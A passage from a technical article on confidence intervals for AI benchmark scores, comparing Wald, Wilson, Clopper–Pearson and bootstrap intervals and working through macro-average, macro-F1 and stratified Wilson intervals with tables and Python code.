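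| Percentile bootstrap | 82.5% | 16.6% | 18.3 points | 91.0% |

The 16.6% coverage for Wald and the bootstrap is about what the binomial distribution predicts for 10 questions and a true accuracy of 98%. The model gets all 10 right 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰ = 0.817). Both methods then give a zero-width interval at 100%, which misses the true value, so their coverage cannot exceed 18.3%. The uniform prior has 81.0% coverage because its interval contains 98% only when the score is perfect. For 9 out of 10, the interval stops at 97.7%.

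The averages for Wald and the bootstrap are low partly because 7 of the 12 true accuracies are at most 10% or at least 90%. On the real results, the bootstrap covered the true value 85.5% of the time with 15 questions and 95.3% with 100, while Wilson's coverage stayed between 95.6% and 96.2% over the same range. Jeffreys did about as well as Wilson overall, but Arawjo made Wilson the default because it is not Bayesian and so is consistent with the rest of the package.

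Statisticians disagree about whether to judge an interval by its average or its worst-case coverage. George Casella, in a published comment on the paper by Brown and colleagues, objected that Wilson's interval does not guarantee its stated coverage: "when you say 95% you should mean 95%!" Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta agreed, and pointed to intervals that guarantee coverage but are narrower than Clopper–Pearson. Brown and colleagues replied that these could still be 8% to 10% longer than Jeffreys or Wilson intervals. They also argued that coverage is approximate anyway, because most statistical models are only approximately true.

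Clopper–Pearson guarantees 95% coverage only if the questions are independent draws from the population of interest, which benchmark questions rarely are. For an ordinary leaderboard, such a doubtful guarantee doesn't seem to justify a 10% wider interval. But average coverage over all accuracies from 0% to 100% is also of limited use to someone testing models that all score above 95%, who needs to know the coverage near 100%.

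### Clustered questions and paired models

These single-accuracy formulas don't account for questions that share a source. Bowyer and colleagues simulated groups of questions in which the model's accuracy varied from group to group. On small tests, Wilson intervals, Clopper–Pearson intervals, and normal-theory intervals with clustered standard errors all covered the true value too rarely. Only a Bayesian model that included the groups reached the intended coverage at every test size. That model assumed the same kind of variation between groups that the simulation used, so it could do worse on real clusters.

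They also simulated two models answering the same questions, with results that were usually positively correlated. The normal-theory and bootstrap intervals for the difference in accuracy again fell short on small tests, while a Bayesian method that modelled the correlation did well.

Arawjo found a simpler alternative in the Bonett–Price interval, an adjusted Wald interval for paired results. Its lowest coverage was 91.7%, compared with 89.0% for the Bayesian method, and it ran about 80 times faster. These simulations included cases in which nearly all the disagreements favoured one model, and in the worst of them the bootstrap's coverage was 1%.

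### Large tests

Adding questions does not steadily improve the coverage of the 95% Wald interval. For a true accuracy of 80%, Brown and colleagues calculate a coverage of 94.6% with 30 questions but 92.8% with 98. For a true accuracy of 99.5%, coverage falls sharply at 592 questions, recovers to 94.8% at 953, then drops to 85.2% at 954. It drops again at 1,279, 1,583 and 1,876 questions, the last time to 89.8%. The Wald interval performs worse at higher confidence levels. On any test of 45 questions or fewer, the 99% interval has less than 99% coverage at every possible true accuracy.

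Brown and colleagues collected the advice on sample size in 11 popular textbooks. Some books ask only for a "quite large" n, which is too vague to check. Others require at least 5 observed right answers and 5 observed wrong ones. An evaluator can check this, but coverage is calculated over all possible samples, including perfect scores, which fail the rule but still need an interval.

Miller nevertheless recommends normal-theory standard errors for benchmarks with many questions. By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent scores is approximately normal whatever the distribution of the individual scores, as long as their variance is finite. The same approach therefore works for right-or-wrong marks and partial credit, and it extends to clustered questions and paired differences. Miller also considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the estimator is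 complicated.

Miller's examples include HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems. For 137 correct answers (83.5%), the Wald interval runs from 77.9% to 89.2% and the Wilson interval from 77.1% to 88.4%, a difference that hardly matters. For 161 correct answers (98.2%), the Wald interval runs from 96.1% to 100.2% and the Wilson interval from 94.8% to 99.4%.

Bowyer and colleagues accept that normal-theory intervals usually work when their assumptions hold. But they argue that it is hard to tell in advance whether n is large enough, and that the alternatives are just as easy to compute and no worse on large tests. They add that a large benchmark often consists of small sub-tasks, and a large total number of questions does not make the approximation valid for each of them.

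The number of questions, n, is by itself a poor guide to how far the Wilson centre shifts relative to the standard error. For a high score with w wrong answers, the centre lies about 1.92/n below the observed accuracy and the standard error is about √w / n, so the shift is about 1.92/√w standard errors. With 10 wrong answers it is 0.6 standard errors, whether the test has 200 questions or 5,000. With 100 wrong answers it is 0.2.

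If a model's expected numbers of right and wrong answers are both at least 10, the lowest coverage on large tests approaches 90.5% for Wald intervals and 93.8% for Wilson intervals, according to Brown and colleagues. A model with a true accuracy of 98% only just meets this condition on a 500-question test, with 10 expected wrong answers.

Bowyer and colleagues have the better argument for a single accuracy score on right-or-wrong questions, because the Wilson interval takes no extra work. Miller's approach is more useful for partial credit, where the Wilson formula does not directly apply.

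### Choosing a method

Brown and colleagues recommend Wilson or Jeffreys for up to 40 observations. For more than 40, they recommend Agresti–Coull because all three perform similarly and it is the easiest to present. In their comment on the paper, Agresti and Coull preferred Wilson for practical work and kept their own interval for elementary courses. Computers make Wilson easy to calculate, so it is a reasonable default at any sample size.

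The Wilson interval needs an adjustment for models that score close to 100%, because its upper limit can be too low there. Brown and colleagues replace the 95% upper limit with 1 − 0.051/n for one wrong answer and 1 − 0.355/n for two. On tests of more than 50 questions, they also use 1 − 0.818/n for three. For 98 out of 100, this raises the upper limit from 99.4% to 99.6% and leaves the lower limit unchanged. The adjustment removes the deepest dips in coverage, including the one to about 84%. Near 0%, the same adjustment applies to the lower limit, with right answers in place of wrong ones.

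For independent questions marked right or wrong, this gives the following rule:

| Situation | Interval |
|---|---|
| Up to 40 questions | Wilson or modified Jeffreys |
| More than 40 questions | Wilson; Agresti–Coull is also acceptable |
| True accuracy probably close to 0% or 100%, any n | Wilson with the adjusted limits |
| Coverage must be at least 95%, any n | Clopper–Pearson |
| At least 100 right and 100 wrong answers expected | Wilson; Wald gives nearly the same result |

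The evaluator should choose an interval method before seeing the scores. Computing Wald intervals and switching to another method only after a perfect score is a third procedure, whose coverage can differ from that of either method.

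## The standard error of a macro average

The standard error of a macro average must be calculated from the standard errors of the category accuracies. The delta method is the general rule for such calculations, and it takes a simple form for a macro average.

### The delta method for several estimates

Let g be a smooth function of J true accuracies p_1, …, p_J. An evaluator estimates it by putting the observed accuracies into the same function. If these are close to the true values, a straight-line approximation describes the error:

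g(p̂_1, …, p̂_J) ≈ g(p_1, …, p_J) + g_1 (p̂_1 − p_1) + … + g_J (p̂_J − p_J)

Here g_c is the partial derivative of g with respect to p_c, or how fast g changes when only category c changes. The variance of the right-hand side follows from the ordinary rule for sums:

Var(ĝ) ≈ Σ g_c² Var(p̂_c) + 2 Σ g_c g_d Cov(p̂_c, p̂_d)

The second sum runs over all pairs of different categories. The interval is the estimate plus or minus z times the square root of this variance. Bowyer and colleagues give the same rule in matrix form. The rule is an approximation because g may curve between the true values and the observed ones.

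A weighted average M = Σ w_c p_c doesn't curve. Its derivative with respect to p_c is the weight w_c, whatever the accuracies are, so the straight line is the function itself. If the categories are independent, the covariances are zero and the variance is exactly

Var(M̂) = Σ w_c² p_c (1 − p_c) / n_c

For a macro average, every weight is 1/J. Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2025) give the version with covariances in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* and point out that positive covariances make the true variance larger than this formula gives.

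Two approximations remain in the interval. The first is using p̂_c in place of the unknown p_c. On average, the estimated variance p̂_c (1 − p̂_c) / n_c is (n_c − 1) / n_c times the true variance. The difference is negligible for a category with 400 questions, but with two questions the estimate averages half the true variance. A category with a single question has an observed accuracy of either 0% or 100%, so its estimated variance is always zero. Dividing by n_c − 1 instead of n_c removes this bias for categories with two or more questions.

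The other approximation is to treat the macro average as normally distributed. A sum of many similar contributions is close to normal, but most of a macro average's variance may come from one small category, and then the average's distribution has much the same shape as that category's.

### The five-category example

| Category | Correct | Accuracy | Standard error | Share of macro variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
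| A | 360 of 400 | 90% | 1.5 points | 1.6% |
| B | 85 of 100 | 85% | 3.6 points | 8.9% |
| C | 48 of 50 | 96% | 2.8 points | 5.4% |
| D | 25 of 25 | 100% | 0 points | 0% |
| E | 12 of 20 | 60% | 11.0 points | 84.1% |

The squared standard errors add up to 0.014268. Dividing by 5² and taking the square root gives a standard error of 2.39 points for the macro average. The 95% interval is 86.2% plus or minus 4.7 points, or 81.5% to 90.9%. In Python:

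```python
import numpy as np

k = np.array([360, 85, 48, 25, 12])
n = np.array([400, 100, 50, 25, 20])
p = k / n
w = np.full(len(n), 1 / len(n))

macro = np.sum(w * p)
se = np.sqrt(np.sum(w**2 * p * (1 - p) / n))
print(macro, se)  # about 0.862 and 0.0239
```

With n − 1 in place of n, the standard error is 2.44 points. Other weights only require a change to `w`. For the user with half of all tasks in category E, whose weighted accuracy was 76.4%, the standard error is 5.5 points.

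Category E has 20 of the 595 questions and accounts for 84% of the variance. The normal approximation is tolerable here because the distribution of the number of right answers out of 20 is nearly symmetric when the accuracy is around 60%. The approximation would be worse if E's accuracy were 95%.

Category D's perfect score adds nothing to the estimated variance, the same fault that gives the Wald interval zero width. If D's true accuracy were 96%, its variance would raise the standard error from 2.39 to 2.51 points. The increase is small only because category E contributes most of the variance. A model with a perfect score in every category would have a macro average with a standard error of zero. Wilson limits can fix this, but using them in an average takes some care.

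Longjohn and colleagues give a more extreme example with three tasks of 200, 10,000 and 20,000 questions. Two models each get exactly half the questions right on the two larger tasks, and they get 100 and 115 right on the smallest. Their macro-averaged accuracies differ by 2.5 points, with a bootstrap interval from −0.97 to 5.9 points. If the models' results are treated as independent, the variance formula shows that the 200-question task accounts for 97% of the variance of that difference.

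They then use a Bayesian model to narrow the interval to between 0.3 and 2.1 points. But the prior carries as much weight as about 4,000 questions per task and is centred on 50% for the first language model and 52.5% for the second, so most of the narrowing comes from assuming in advance how accurate each one is.

### Macro and micro widths

The micro average in the same example has a standard error of 1.28 points, about half that of the macro average. When the categories are equal in size, however, the macro average is more precise.

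Suppose that each of the J categories has m questions, so that n = Jm. The macro and micro averages are then the same number, p̄. The variance of the macro average is

(1/J²) Σ p_c (1 − p_c) / m = (1/n) × mean of p_c (1 − p_c)

The mean of p_c (1 − p_c) is p̄ minus the mean of p_c². The mean of p_c² equals p̄² plus s², where s² is the variance of the accuracies across categories (with divisor J). Therefore

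macro variance = p̄ (1 − p̄) / n − s² / n

The first term is the binomial variance of the micro average, and s² cannot be negative, so the macro interval is no wider than the micro one. The two have the same width only if the model is equally accurate in every category. The observed accuracies satisfy the same identity, so the result also holds for the estimated standard errors.

The difference arises because the binomial formula lets the mix of categories vary between samples of questions, while the macro formula holds it fixed. An evaluator who fixes the category sizes can also use the weighted-average formula, with weights n_c / n, for the micro average. In the example, this gives 1.25 points instead of 1.28.

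With 119 questions in each of the five categories and the same accuracies, the macro standard error would be 1.29 points. The total is still 595 questions, so the rest of the 2.39 points comes from the uneven split. If all categories had the same accuracy, the variance would depend on the sizes only through Σ 1/n_c, and the macro average would be as precise as a single accuracy on

J² / Σ (1/n_c)

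questions. For sizes of 400, 100, 50, 25 and 20, that is 204. In *DiagnosticIQ*, where one type of equipment accounts for 58% of the questions, the other 15 types share the remaining 42%, and the macro average depends heavily on them.

Small categories do not always widen the macro interval. If a model gets 50 of 100 right in one category and 49 of 50 in another, the macro standard error is 2.7 points and the micro standard error is 3.9. The macro error is smaller because the smaller category has an accuracy near 100% and adds little variance.

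### Where extra questions help most

One more question in category c lowers the variance by about

w_c² p_c (1 − p_c) / ( n_c (n_c + 1) )

In the example, adding one question to E reduces the variance about 1,000 times as much as adding one to A. If the accuracies stay the same, adding 20 questions to E lowers the standard error from 2.39 to 1.82 points, while adding 400 to A lowers it only to 2.38.

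For a fixed total number of questions, the variance is lowest when n_c is proportional to w_c √( p_c (1 − p_c) ). With 595 questions, this allocation would give a standard error of 1.10 points, but it would assign no questions to D, because D's estimated variance is zero. An equal split gives 1.29 points and requires no guesses about the accuracies, so it's the safer plan for a macro-averaged benchmark.

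Some scores, such as the overall score in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), average normalized evaluation results within each category and then across categories. An evaluation's weight is therefore 1 divided by the product of the number of categories and the number of evaluations in its category. With five categories, the only evaluation in a category has a weight of 20%, and each evaluation in a category of four has a weight of 5%. If their standard errors are equal, the first contributes 16 times as much variance to the score, so adding questions to categories with a single, short evaluation is an effective way to reduce the score's standard error.

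### If the categories are also a sample

All of these standard errors treat the categories as fixed. They measure how much the score would vary with new questions from the same five categories. A reader may instead want to know the model's average performance over a larger set of possible categories that includes these five. The choice of categories is then another source of variation.

The simplest interval for this target treats the five category accuracies as five observations. Their standard deviation (with divisor 4) is 15.7 points, so the standard error of their mean is 15.7 / √5 = 7.0 points. With so few observations, the multiplier should come from Student's t-distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, which gives 2.776 instead of 1.96. The interval is 86.2% ± 19.5 points, or 66.7% to 105.7%.

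The upper limit is impossible, and the t interval assumes roughly normal scores, which is doubtful with one category at 60% and the rest at 85% or higher. The interval's width is still informative. Question sampling accounts for only about 12% of the squared standard error, and differences between categories account for the rest. Even with unlimited questions in each category, the interval would be about plus or minus 18 points, so making it much narrower would require more categories.

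Real benchmarks show similar proportions. *From tests to effect sizes* (Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos, 2025) tested four language models on the same question-answering benchmark in 12 languages. The standard deviation between languages was 5 to 12 points, depending on the model. Within a language, resampling the questions and repeating the answers gave a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.5 points on average.

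They also reanalysed results from 61 datasets for named-entity recognition, the task of finding names in text. The standard errors of the overall scores were mostly between 0.1 and 0.5 points with the datasets fixed. When the simulation also resampled the datasets, all were at least 0.5 points and many were far larger.

Sälevä and colleagues conclude that fixed leaderboards understate the total variability. This is right if the claim is about languages in general, since a benchmark's languages are a selection from thousands (although rarely a random one). It is less convincing for categories that define what the benchmark measures. A licensing exam with five required subjects has no wider population of subjects, so a t interval that treats them as a sample is not useful. The fixed-category interval is the better default for a leaderboard score, provided that the table labels it as such. *Beam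 Model Technical Report* does this for differences between models. Its bootstrap intervals cover the sampling of evaluation tasks "under the fixed evaluation setup", and it lists sources of error they omit, such as variation in training and systematic grading errors.

### The log-odds of the macro average

The delta method is only approximate for nonlinear functions, such as the log-odds of the macro average, ln( M / (1 − M) ). The log-odds can take any value from minus to plus infinity, so an interval computed on this scale and converted back always stays between 0% and 100%.

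The derivative of the log-odds is 1 / ( M (1 − M) ), so the delta method gives

SE of log-odds ≈ SE(M̂) / ( M̂ (1 − M̂) )

In the example, the log-odds is ln(0.862 / 0.138) = 1.832 and its standard error is 0.0239 / 0.119 = 0.201, so the interval runs from 1.438 to 2.226. We convert each limit x back with 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which gives 80.8% to 90.3%, compared with 81.5% to 90.9% for the plain interval.

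The delta method is approximate because it treats the slope of the log-odds function as constant. It uses the derivative at 86.2%, which is 8.4, but the derivative is 6.6 at 81.5% and 12.1 at 90.9%. The approximation matters more near 100%. A macro average of 98% with a standard error of 1.5 points has a plain interval from 95.1% to 100.9% and a log-odds interval from 91.6% to 99.5%.

The log-odds interval has a more sensible shape for high scores because it extends further down than up. But it is computed from the standard error of the macro average, to which a category with a perfect score contributes zero, and it is undefined when the macro average is 100%.

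### Macro-F1

Text-classification benchmarks often report macro-F1, the mean of the per-class F1 scores. The F1 score for a class is the harmonic mean of recall and precision (the share of texts the model assigns to that class that belong to it). F1 is a ratio of counts, so the weighted-average formula does not apply.

Takahashi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence interval for micro-averaged F1 and macro-averaged F1 scores*, derived its standard error with the delta method. They illustrate it with 100 cases in three classes:

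| | True class 1 | True class 2 | True class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Labelled 2 | 5 | 70 | 2 |
| Labelled 3 | 0 | 2 | 15 |

Let p_ij be the probability that a case gets label i and has true class j. For class i, let d_i be the sum of the probabilities in row i plus the sum in column i. Then

F_i = 2 p_ii / d_i

and macro-F1 is the mean of F_i over the r classes. The gradient has two kinds of entry. For correct labels it is

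g_ii = 2 (1 − F_i) / (r d_i)

and for a case of class j with the wrong label i it is

g_ij = − ( F_i / d_i + F_j / d_j ) / r

A wrong label counts against two classes, since it lowers the precision of one and the recall of the other. The cell counts follow a multinomial distribution, the extension of the binomial to more than two outcomes. Its covariances would normally add a second term to the variance, but that term is zero here because multiplying every cell by the same number leaves F1 unchanged. What remains is

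Var(macro-F1) ≈ (1/n) Σ p_ij g_ij²

with the sum over all cells. In the example, the F1 scores are 30.8%, 92.7% and 83.3%, so macro-F1 is 68.9%. Its standard error is 6.5 points, and the interval runs from 56.2% to 81.7%. Class 1 dominates, much as category E did. Its row and column contain only 11 of the 100 cases but supply 87% of the variance.

A second definition of macro-F1 first averages precision and recall over the classes and then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. It gives 69.1% here, but in one of Takahashi and colleagues' simulated scenarios the two definitions differ by 11 points (44% and 55%). A table should therefore state which definition it uses. *Comparing supervised machine learning and large language models in title-abstract screening* computes its F1 intervals by Takahashi and colleagues' method with confidenceinterval, a Python library that lets users apply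 the method without programming the gradient themselves.

*Confidence Intervals for the F1 Score* (Lam, Gopal and Qian, 2023) proposes two Wilson-type intervals for the F1 score of a single class, as alternatives to the delta method. One way to obtain such an interval is to start from q, the number of true positives divided by the sum of true positives, false positives and false negatives. Because q is an ordinary proportion, it has Wilson limits, which F1 = 2q / (1 + q) converts to limits for F1. Class 3 has q = 15/21, which gives an F1 interval from 66.7% to 92.6%. The delta method gives 70.2% to 96.5%.

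### How well macro-F1 intervals perform

Takahashi and colleagues simulated a million datasets for each of several sample sizes in three scenarios. The table shows the coverage of their 95% interval for macro-F1, the mean of the per-class F1 scores.

| Cases | Equal classes | One class has 80% of cases, model best on it | One class has 80% of cases, model finds 40% of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 90.1% | 79.0% | 87.0% |
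| 50 | 93.5% | 86.4% | 91.8% |
| 100 | 93.8% | 91.4% | 93.6% |
| 500 | 94.9% | 94.4% | 94.7% |
| 1,000 | 94.8% | 94.7% | 94.9% |

The number of cases in the rarest classes is a better guide to coverage than the total number of cases. In the middle scenario, 100 cases include only about 10 from each of the two rare classes, and coverage is still only 91.4%. Takahashi and colleagues expect few problems in practice because most applications have large samples, but this is too optimistic for benchmarks with many classes.

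André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, reached a similar conclusion from real results. They took the outputs of 19 models on 12 image-classification tasks, fitted a smooth distribution to each, and drew thousands of synthetic test sets from it. Bootstrap intervals for accuracy reached about 94% coverage with around 50 images. Intervals for balanced accuracy, the macro average of recall over the classes, needed three times as many images to reach the same coverage. Coverage also improved more slowly for macro-F1 than for micro-F1. With 50 images, 18 of the 23 cases of unusually poor coverage for balanced accuracy came from datasets with unequal class sizes. Macro and micro intervals did not differ consistently in width, so the lower coverage of macro intervals would be hard to detect from their width.

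The bootstrap does not solve the problem for small samples. Anglin simulated two-class F1 scores with 10% of texts in the class of interest. With 30 to 100 texts, the percentile bootstrap rarely reached 90% coverage. Adding one invented text to each of the four cells of the confusion matrix before resampling brought coverage close to 95%. Bowyer and colleagues got good coverage from a Bayesian interval whose uniform prior likewise adds one to each cell.

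Both tests used two classes, and the correction does not extend easily to macro-F1. The number of cells in the confusion matrix grows with the square of the number of classes, so a 20-class benchmark has 400. Adding one invented text per cell to a test of 300 texts would mean more invented texts than real ones.

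## Carrying the Wilson correction into the macro average

It seems natural to build the interval for a macro average from the category Wilson intervals, since a Wilson interval has some width even for a perfect score. In the five-category example, where the macro average is 86.2% and the plain interval runs from 81.5% to 90.9%, different ways of doing this give lower limits from 75.1% to 81.6%. Some of these methods also get worse as the number of categories grows.

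In the formulas below, l_c and u_c are the Wilson limits for category c, h_c is half the distance between them, w_c is the category's weight (1/J for a macro average) and M̂ is the observed macro average.

### Wilson half-widths around the observed average

The smallest change to the plain interval is to replace each category's Wald half-width with its Wilson half-width:

M̂ ± √( Σ w_c² h_c² )

*DiagnosticIQ* computes its macro intervals this way. In the example, the five Wilson half-widths are 3.0, 7.0, 6.2, 6.7 and 19.7 points, and the macro interval is 86.2% ± 4.6 points, or 81.6% to 90.8%.

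This interval is slightly narrower than the plain one, even though the correction is supposed to add missing uncertainty. The correction raises category D's half-width from 0 to 6.7 points, but it lowers category E's from 21.5 to 19.7 points, because Wilson intervals are narrower than Wald intervals at E's accuracy of 60%. The formula adds the squares of the half-widths, and E's square falls by 72 while those of C and D together rise by only 53.

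By centring these half-widths on the observed average, the method also repeats the mistake of printing a score plus or minus its Wilson half-width.

### Averaging the category limits

Another simple idea is to average the five lower limits and the five upper limits:

Σ w_c l_c to Σ w_c u_c

Averaging the 95% limits gives 75.1% to 92.1%, which is 17 points wide, compared with 9.4 for the plain interval. This would be appropriate if a model that was unlucky in one category was always equally unlucky in the others. When categories are independent, good and bad luck partly cancel. For J categories of the same size and accuracy, the averaged limits are about √J times too far apart, so with 57 categories the interval is about 7.5 times too wide.

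### Square-and-add

The square-and-add interval keeps the observed average and treats the two directions separately:

lower limit = M̂ − √( Σ w_c² (p̂_c − l_c)² )

upper limit = M̂ + √( Σ w_c² (u_c − p̂_c)² )

In the example, the lower limits are 3.3, 8.3, 9.5, 13.3 and 21.3 points below the scores, and the upper limits are 2.6, 5.7, 2.9, 0 and 18.1 points above them. The interval for the macro average runs from 80.5% to 90.1%. Category D's perfect score now correctly affects only the lower limit.

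The method also has the name MOVER, for "method of variance estimates recovery". Tang (2021), in *MOVER confidence intervals for a difference or ratio effect parameter*, traces the idea to an interval by Howe for the sum of two means. *Confidence Intervals for the Risk Difference in Combined Unilateral and Bilateral Data* (2026) credits Zou and Donner with the general method, and explains that it estimates the variance near each limit instead of at the observed value. For Wilson limits we can see this directly, because a Wilson limit is by definition z standard errors away from the score:

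(p̂_c − l_c)² = z² l_c (1 − l_c) / n_c

Each squared distance therefore contains the variance that would apply if the true accuracy were at the limit. Category D has zero observed variance but nonzero variance at its lower limit of 86.7%. If the category intervals are Wald intervals, each squared distance contains the observed variance instead, and the method reduces to the plain interval, as *Robust statistical inference for the matched net benefit* (2020) points out for a difference of two proportions.

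The square-and-add limits always lie between 0% and 100%. The square root of a sum of squares is never larger than the sum of the distances being squared, so the square-and-add interval lies within the interval from the averaged Wilson limits, which are all between 0% and 100%.

Zou, Huang and Zhang (2009), in *A note on confidence interval estimation for a linear function*, proposed the version with Wilson limits for any weighted sum of proportions. They found that its average coverage was close to the stated level and its intervals were narrower than an adjusted Wald method's. The average hides a problem with high accuracies, described below.

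### The stratified Wilson interval

Yan and Su (2010), in *Stratified Wilson and Newcombe Confidence Intervals for Multiple Binomial Proportions*, narrow the category intervals and then average their limits. They developed the method for clinical trials and applied it to a vaccine trial with several centres. According to *The FREQ Procedure*, in the manual for the statistical package SAS, the confidence level of the category intervals is chosen so that the combined interval has the intended level.

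Let s_c = √( p̂_c (1 − p̂_c) / n_c ) be the standard error for category c. The category intervals use a reduced z:

z′ = z × √( Σ w_c² s_c² ) / Σ w_c s_c

The numerator is the standard error of the macro average, and the denominator is what it would be if the category errors never cancelled. To a first approximation, their ratio is the factor by which the width of the averaged interval needs to shrink. In the example, the ratio is 0.1194 / 0.1880 = 0.635, so z′ is 1.25. Each category then gets a 79% interval, and averaging the limits gives 79.8% to 90.3% for the macro average.

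The following code computes both intervals:

```python
import numpy as np

def wilson(k, n, z):
    p = k / n
    centre = (k + z**2 / 2) / (n + z**2)
    half = z / (n + z**2) * np.sqrt(n * p * (1 - p) + z**2 / 4)
    return centre - half, centre + half

k = np.array([360, 85, 48, 25, 12])
n = np.array([400, 100, 50, 25, 20])
w = np.full(len(n), 1 / len(n))
p, z = k / n, 1.96
macro = np.sum(w * p)

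low, high = wilson(k, n, z)
print(macro - np.sqrt(np.sum((w * (p - low))**2)),
      macro + np.sqrt(np.sum((w * (high - p))**2)))  # 0.805, 0.901

s = w * np.sqrt(p * (1 - p) / n)
z_reduced = z * np.sqrt(np.sum(s**2)) / np.sum(s)    # 1.25
low, high = wilson(k, n, z_reduced)
print(np.sum(w * low), np.sum(w * high))             # 0.798, 0.903
```

R has ready-made functions, but their default settings are wrong for a macro average. According to *R/prop_ci.R*, a source file of the R package cicalc, the package's function sets the weights to make the interval short unless the user supplies them. On the example data, category E would get a weight of about 1% instead of 20%. The manual page *ci_prop_wilson_strata* shows how to set equal weights. The function also returns the micro average (the pooled accuracy) as its estimate. In the version from August 2025, a user who passes a data frame through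 the `data` argument gets a Jeffreys interval for the pooled answers, which ignores the categories. RDocumentation's *h_proportions* describes the same default weights in another package, tern.

In a related objection to Yan and Su's method, Tang argues that the averaged limits are not a valid interval for the weighted average if the weights come from the data and the categories differ in accuracy. This objection doesn't apply to a macro average, because its weights are fixed in advance.

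### Why small corrections add up

In the five-category example, averaging the Wilson centres and using the combined half-width from the first method gives 83.6% plus or minus 4.6 points, or 79.0% to 88.2%. This interval is 2.6 points too low, though it still overlaps heavily with the others. An evaluator might use this method because, for one category, the Wilson centre's shift towards 50% is small compared with the width of the interval.

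The result is much worse with more categories. Suppose a benchmark has 57 categories of 100 questions, and the model's true accuracy is 90% in each. A score of 90 out of 100 has a Wilson centre of 88.5%, which is 1.5 points low. The shift has the same direction in every category, so the average of the 57 centres is also 1.5 points low. But random errors partly cancel, so the half-width of the macro interval shrinks from 5.9 points for one category to 0.8 for all 57. The interval is then centred almost two half-widths below the true value.

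Bayesian simulation can have the same problem. A common method is to give each category a uniform prior, draw an accuracy from each category's Beta posterior, average the draws, and repeat this thousands of times. The interval is the middle 95% of the averages. In the five-category example, it runs from about 80% to 89%. But a uniform prior lowers the estimate for a category with 90 correct answers out of 100 to 91/102, or 89.2%. With 57 such categories, the average is also 0.8 points low, which is about two standard errors. The Jeffreys prior halves the shift, to about one standard error.

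Independent uniform priors combine into a strong prior on the macro average, even though each one seems harmless by itself. The mean of 57 independent uniform variables has a standard deviation of only 3.8 points, so the combined prior puts 95% probability on a macro average between about 42% and 58%.

This table gives approximate coverage for 95% intervals when every category has 100 questions and a true accuracy of 90%:

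| Categories | Half-width of plain interval | Averaged Wilson centres | Independent uniform priors | Square-and-add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.6 points | 83% | 93% | 94% |
| 20 | 1.3 points | 40% | 80% | 94% |
| 57 | 0.8 points | 3% | 51% | 93% |

Square-and-add does far better because its interval is built around the observed average, but its coverage also declines. For 90 out of 100, the Wilson limits are 7.4 points below the score and 4.5 points above it. This asymmetry suits the skewed distribution of a single category's score, but the average of many categories is distributed almost symmetrically, so the upper limit is too close to the average and the lower limit too far from it. With 57 categories, the upper limit is below the true value about 6% of the time, and the lower limit is above it less than 1% of the time. Under a normal approximation, coverage approaches about 92.5%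 as the number of categories grows.

Published simulations with smaller categories show a larger drop. Price and Bonett (2014), in *A comparison of two varying coefficient meta-analysis methods*, simulated average differences between two groups of proportions. In one set of conditions, the first group's proportions were between 85% and 95% and the second group's between 5% and 15%. Counting failures instead of successes in the second group makes this the same problem as a macro average of accuracies that are all between 85% and 95%. The categories had 10 to 100 questions. Average coverage of the square-and-add interval fell from 93.6% with 4 categories to 90.5% with 100 categories, and the worst case was 89.4%.

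They found a milder shortfall when all the proportions were between 45% and 55%, where the Wilson centre stays close to the observed proportion. Coverage averaged 93.4% with 100 categories. Near 50%, the Wilson half-width is shorter than the Wald one, which is fine if the interval also uses the Wilson centre. Combining that half-width with the observed score makes the interval too short, and the first method in this section has the same problem.

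Accuracies near 100% are harder still. Escudeiro, Freitas and Afreixo, in *Approximate confidence intervals for a linear combination of binomial proportions*, simulated an equally weighted average of seven proportions between 95% and 100%, with sample sizes from a set of medical studies. The plain interval covered the true average 83.2% of the time and square-and-add 90.6%. Whenever square-and-add missed, its upper limit was below the true average. Its intervals were also wider, averaging 6.4 points compared with 3.7 for the plain interval, so much of the extra width was at the lower end, where it could not prevent these misses.

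These results are consistent with the good average coverage that Zou and colleagues reported. When Escudeiro and colleagues drew true accuracies uniformly from 0% to 100% for three categories of 10 questions, square-and-add covered the true average 95.3% of the time. The shifts for categories below 50% are in the opposite direction to those for categories above 50%, so the errors tend to cancel. They cancel little for a strong model because almost all its categories are above 50%.

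### Applying the correction once

The problem goes away if the pull towards 50% applies to the macro average instead of to each category. Averaging 57 Wilson centres in effect adds 3.84 questions to each category, 219 in all, whereas a single Wilson interval for the macro average adds only 3.84.

The reduced z fixes this without further adjustment. If all J categories have the same size and the same score, the ratio in the formula is 1/√J, so z′² is z²/J. Each category gets 3.84/J extra questions, and the total is again 3.84. The stratified Wilson interval then equals the ordinary Wilson interval for the pooled questions. With 57 categories of 100 questions and 90 correct answers in each, z′ is 0.26, the centre moves by 0.03 points, and the interval runs from 89.2% to 90.8%.

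Tang compared the two approaches in simulated clinical trials with two or three strata. Reduced-z intervals kept their coverage in most cases. Intervals built by squaring and adding across strata had too little coverage in many cases where the treatment groups had unequal sizes. Tang's intervals were for differences between treatments, so the results are only indirect evidence about macro averages, but they agree with the calculation above.

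Survey statisticians have a simpler method, which needs only the macro average and its variance. Liu and Kott, in *Evaluating Alternative One-Sided Coverage Intervals for a Proportion*, describe the general approach of replacing the sample size in an interval formula with an effective sample size:

n* = M̂ (1 − M̂) / Var(M̂)

n* is the number of questions that would give a single accuracy the same standard error as the macro average. In the example, n* is 0.862 × 0.138 / 0.0239² ≈ 208. Putting 208 questions and an accuracy of 86.2% into the Wilson formula gives an interval of 80.9% to 90.2%. According to *The SURVEYFREQ Procedure*, SAS uses a version of this method for survey data, with a further adjustment for degrees of freedom.

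A third option is to divide the extra questions explicitly among the categories. *An Improved Confidence Interval for a Linear Function of Binomial Proportions* (Price and Bonett, 2004) extends the shortcut of adding two right and two wrong answers. With J categories, the method adds 2/J right and 2/J wrong answers to each, then applies the plain formula. In the example, each category gets 0.4 right and 0.4 wrong answers, and the interval is 80.9% to 90.3%. In the 2014 simulations with accuracies between 85% and 95%, this method's coverage averaged 94.6% with 100 categories and never fell below 94.3%. Its intervals were slightly narrower than those from square-and-add.

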